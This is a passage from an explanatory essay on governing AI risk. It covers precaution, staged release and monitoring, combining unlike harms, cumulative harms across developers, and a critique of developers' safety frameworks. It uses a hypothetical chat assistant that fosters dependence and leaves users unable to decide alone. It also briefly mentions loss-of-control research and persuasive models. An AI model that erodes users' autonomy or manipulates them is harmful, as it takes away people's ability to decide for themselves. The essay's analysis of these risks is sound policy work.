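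The rule could also forbid every option, because withholding the assistant can cause harm too. If the company withholds it, many people will ask a rival chatbot, whose effects may be even less well known. Others will get no advice, and some will stay in a job or relationship they would have been better off leaving. If the assistant helped one user in a hundred to make a much better decision, withholding it would deprive 200,000 people of that benefit, and 200,000 is the company's threshold for large-scale harm. A precautionary rule applied only to the harms of release would leave out this loss.

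Workable precaution applies the same standard to each option and gives more weight to the upper figure when the harm would be hard to reverse. It also has to set priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that not every imaginable risk deserves dedicated resources, and suggests considering a risk's severity, its plausibility, and whether feasible safeguards exist. By these criteria, the company should add the question about users' inclinations even before it knows whether the assistant is harmful, because the question is easy to add and remove.

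### Releasing in stages

The company could first offer the assistant to 1 million people instead of all 20 million users, choosing them at random from those who want it, and expand only if the results stay within preset limits. The Code gives expanding access gradually, based on monitoring after release, as an example of a safety measure. Starting small limits how many people a bad product can hurt, and the people still waiting provide a comparison group.

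The company should write down which result will stop the expansion, when it will check for it, and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, managers who have already announced a launch date may find reasons to treat a bad result as a fluke.

This works well when a harm appears quickly and ends when the company withdraws the product. If an update made the assistant recommend a fraudulent investment site, complaints would arrive within days, and the company could undo the update before most users saw the recommendation.

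Early checks can miss a harm that grows slowly. Suppose the company will stop if the rise in lost autonomy exceeds one percentage point, and the true effect grows steadily, reaching 0.6 points after 12 weeks of use and 1.2 after 24. The first million users are below the limit at the 12-week check, so the company admits the other 19 million. It stops at 24 weeks, when the first group exceeds the limit. By then the later users have had the assistant for 12 weeks, and 0.6 per cent of them, or 114,000 people, have lost the ability to decide alone. The company's test counts only losses that last at least four weeks without the assistant, so withdrawing the assistant would not quickly restore that ability.

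The company could set a stricter limit for the early checks. If the effect grows steadily, a rise of one point after a year corresponds to 0.23 points after 12 weeks. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small rise, the company would need to test about 61,000 people in each group. A first stage of 1 million users could supply that many people, though raters would have to judge more than 120,000 written tests. The company could instead keep the first stage small for the whole year, but this would delay the benefits for everyone else.

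Monitoring methods also differ in how well they detect slow harms. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, conversations with the people affected and support for independent research. Feedback and reporting depend on users noticing the problem, but Sharma and colleagues found that people often approved of conversations that could disempower them. Research that follows the same people for a year or more would be much more informative.

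Data from real use has a similar limit. It could show the invented company that some people consult the assistant forty times a week, but not whether they could still manage without it. The EU's taskforce of AI developers discussed such data in July 2026, and according to CADE, the AI Office presented it as a way to support both monitoring and risk assessment.

Even a clear warning may come too late to act on without causing harm. Under the Code, developers should restrict, withdraw or recall a model when necessary, but people who depend on an assistant may suffer when they lose it. The problem is worse for gradual disempowerment. For example, a government that has dismissed the staff who assessed benefit claims cannot simply switch off the AI system that replaced them.

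### Adding up harms that share no unit

The Code requires developers to judge a model's overall risk as well as each separate risk. Judging the overall risk is difficult because some harms involve money or deaths and others involve rights or lost abilities. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly decide on each risk individually and often say nothing about how to combine them.

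One method is a weighted sum of harms and benefits. Suppose the assistant would leave 100,000 people unable to decide alone but save its users from losing €500 million on bad investments. If the company values each person's loss of that ability at €2,000, the total harm is €200 million and the assistant seems worthwhile, but at €10,000 each, the harm is €1 billion and exceeds the savings. The answer changes at €5,000, and the company can't use a market or experiment to determine whether that is the right value. The people harmed may also not be the ones who save money. Some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues propose consulting the public, for example through panels that represent different groups.

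The company could set a limit for each harm instead of a price, and refuse to release the assistant if it exceeded any limit. This prevents the company from trading one person's autonomy for another's savings. But an assistant that came just below the limit for ten harms would pass, even though together they might be worse than a single harm that clearly exceeded its limit. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

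Judging risks one at a time can also be too strict. The Encyclopedia describes two bets on a coin whose bias is unknown. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who considers only the worst case will refuse each bet on its own, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Similarly, two features of an assistant might each look risky alone but offset each other. A single feature might also have offsetting effects. For example, a long memory might increase reliance but also let the assistant notice that a user has stopped making decisions and encourage her to try.

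### Harms that no single developer causes

Every developer can meet its own limit while the total harm keeps growing. Suppose ten companies each promise that their AI systems will make no more than 4 per cent of a country's hiring decisions, and all ten reach that limit. AI then makes 40 per cent of the decisions. If the country's people begin to lose influence at 30 per cent, they have lost some even though every company kept its promise, and no company could have prevented this alone.

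Comparisons with competitors' models make this worse, because the baseline rises with each release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow unnoticed, a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. CADE's two accounts of the July meeting differ slightly on what the clauses allow. According to one, the developer may consider advancing its own model's capabilities; according to the other, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it may consider changing its approach to safety. The reasoning is that a developer's restraint achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. But if several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own. The AI Office told the taskforce that developers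 should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The Code's acceptance test concerns the risks "stemming from the model", so no developer has to show that the combined effect of all models is acceptable. A public body could limit the total harm and divide that limit among developers, as fisheries regulators do with catch quotas. This would require an agreed measure of the harm, and there is none for human influence. Until there is one, regulators could at least require every developer to measure against the same fixed baseline, such as conditions in a particular year before the technology spread. They could then see the total rise even if each step was small.

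### Do developers' frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI developers' safety frameworks rest on unjustified confidence. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, though the series presents the writers' own views rather than MIRI's. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They compare the developer's task to crossing a minefield, where it must avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those it still can't detect. They find that most frameworks attempt the first, some make progress on the second, and almost none deal with the third.

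Persuasion is one of Collman and colleagues' main examples. In its framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not yet understood well enough. It also promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer may leave out a harm if it can show that the risk is low, but not because it doesn't understand the harm. They also criticise Meta for considering only scenarios in which its staff can identify a causal pathway and simulate it, since failing to find a pathway does not mean that none exists.

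They also object that none of the five frameworks includes a process for producing probabilities. They want developers to publish the total risk they expect to create, how reliable their safeguards are, how often tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk they will accept. They would accept even a guess for unknown threats. They consider a rough figure much more useful than none, because a 20 per cent chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2 per cent chance. They suspect that developers avoid such figures because honest ones would alarm investors and lawmakers.

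The best reply to Collman and colleagues is that a number without a basis can create the very confidence they criticise. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can conceal uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A developer who wanted to seem safe could publish 0.2 per cent for unknown threats, and no test could show that the figure should have been 20 per cent. A capability threshold is cruder, but an outsider can test whether a model has crossed it. Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that people would dispute the published numbers, and say that this is largely the purpose of publishing them.

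The reply is stronger against their demand for a probability than against their demand that developers say how much risk they will accept, because a developer can say that without knowing the probability of harm. The hypothetical company could publish its one-point threshold, its limit of 0.20 and the weight it puts on the upper figure, and critics could challenge all three before it ran another trial.

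Developers have since answered some of these criticisms. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, and Anthropic's August 2026 report allows for pathways to harm that it does not list. But outsiders still cannot learn from either document how many people the developer would knowingly allow its products to harm.
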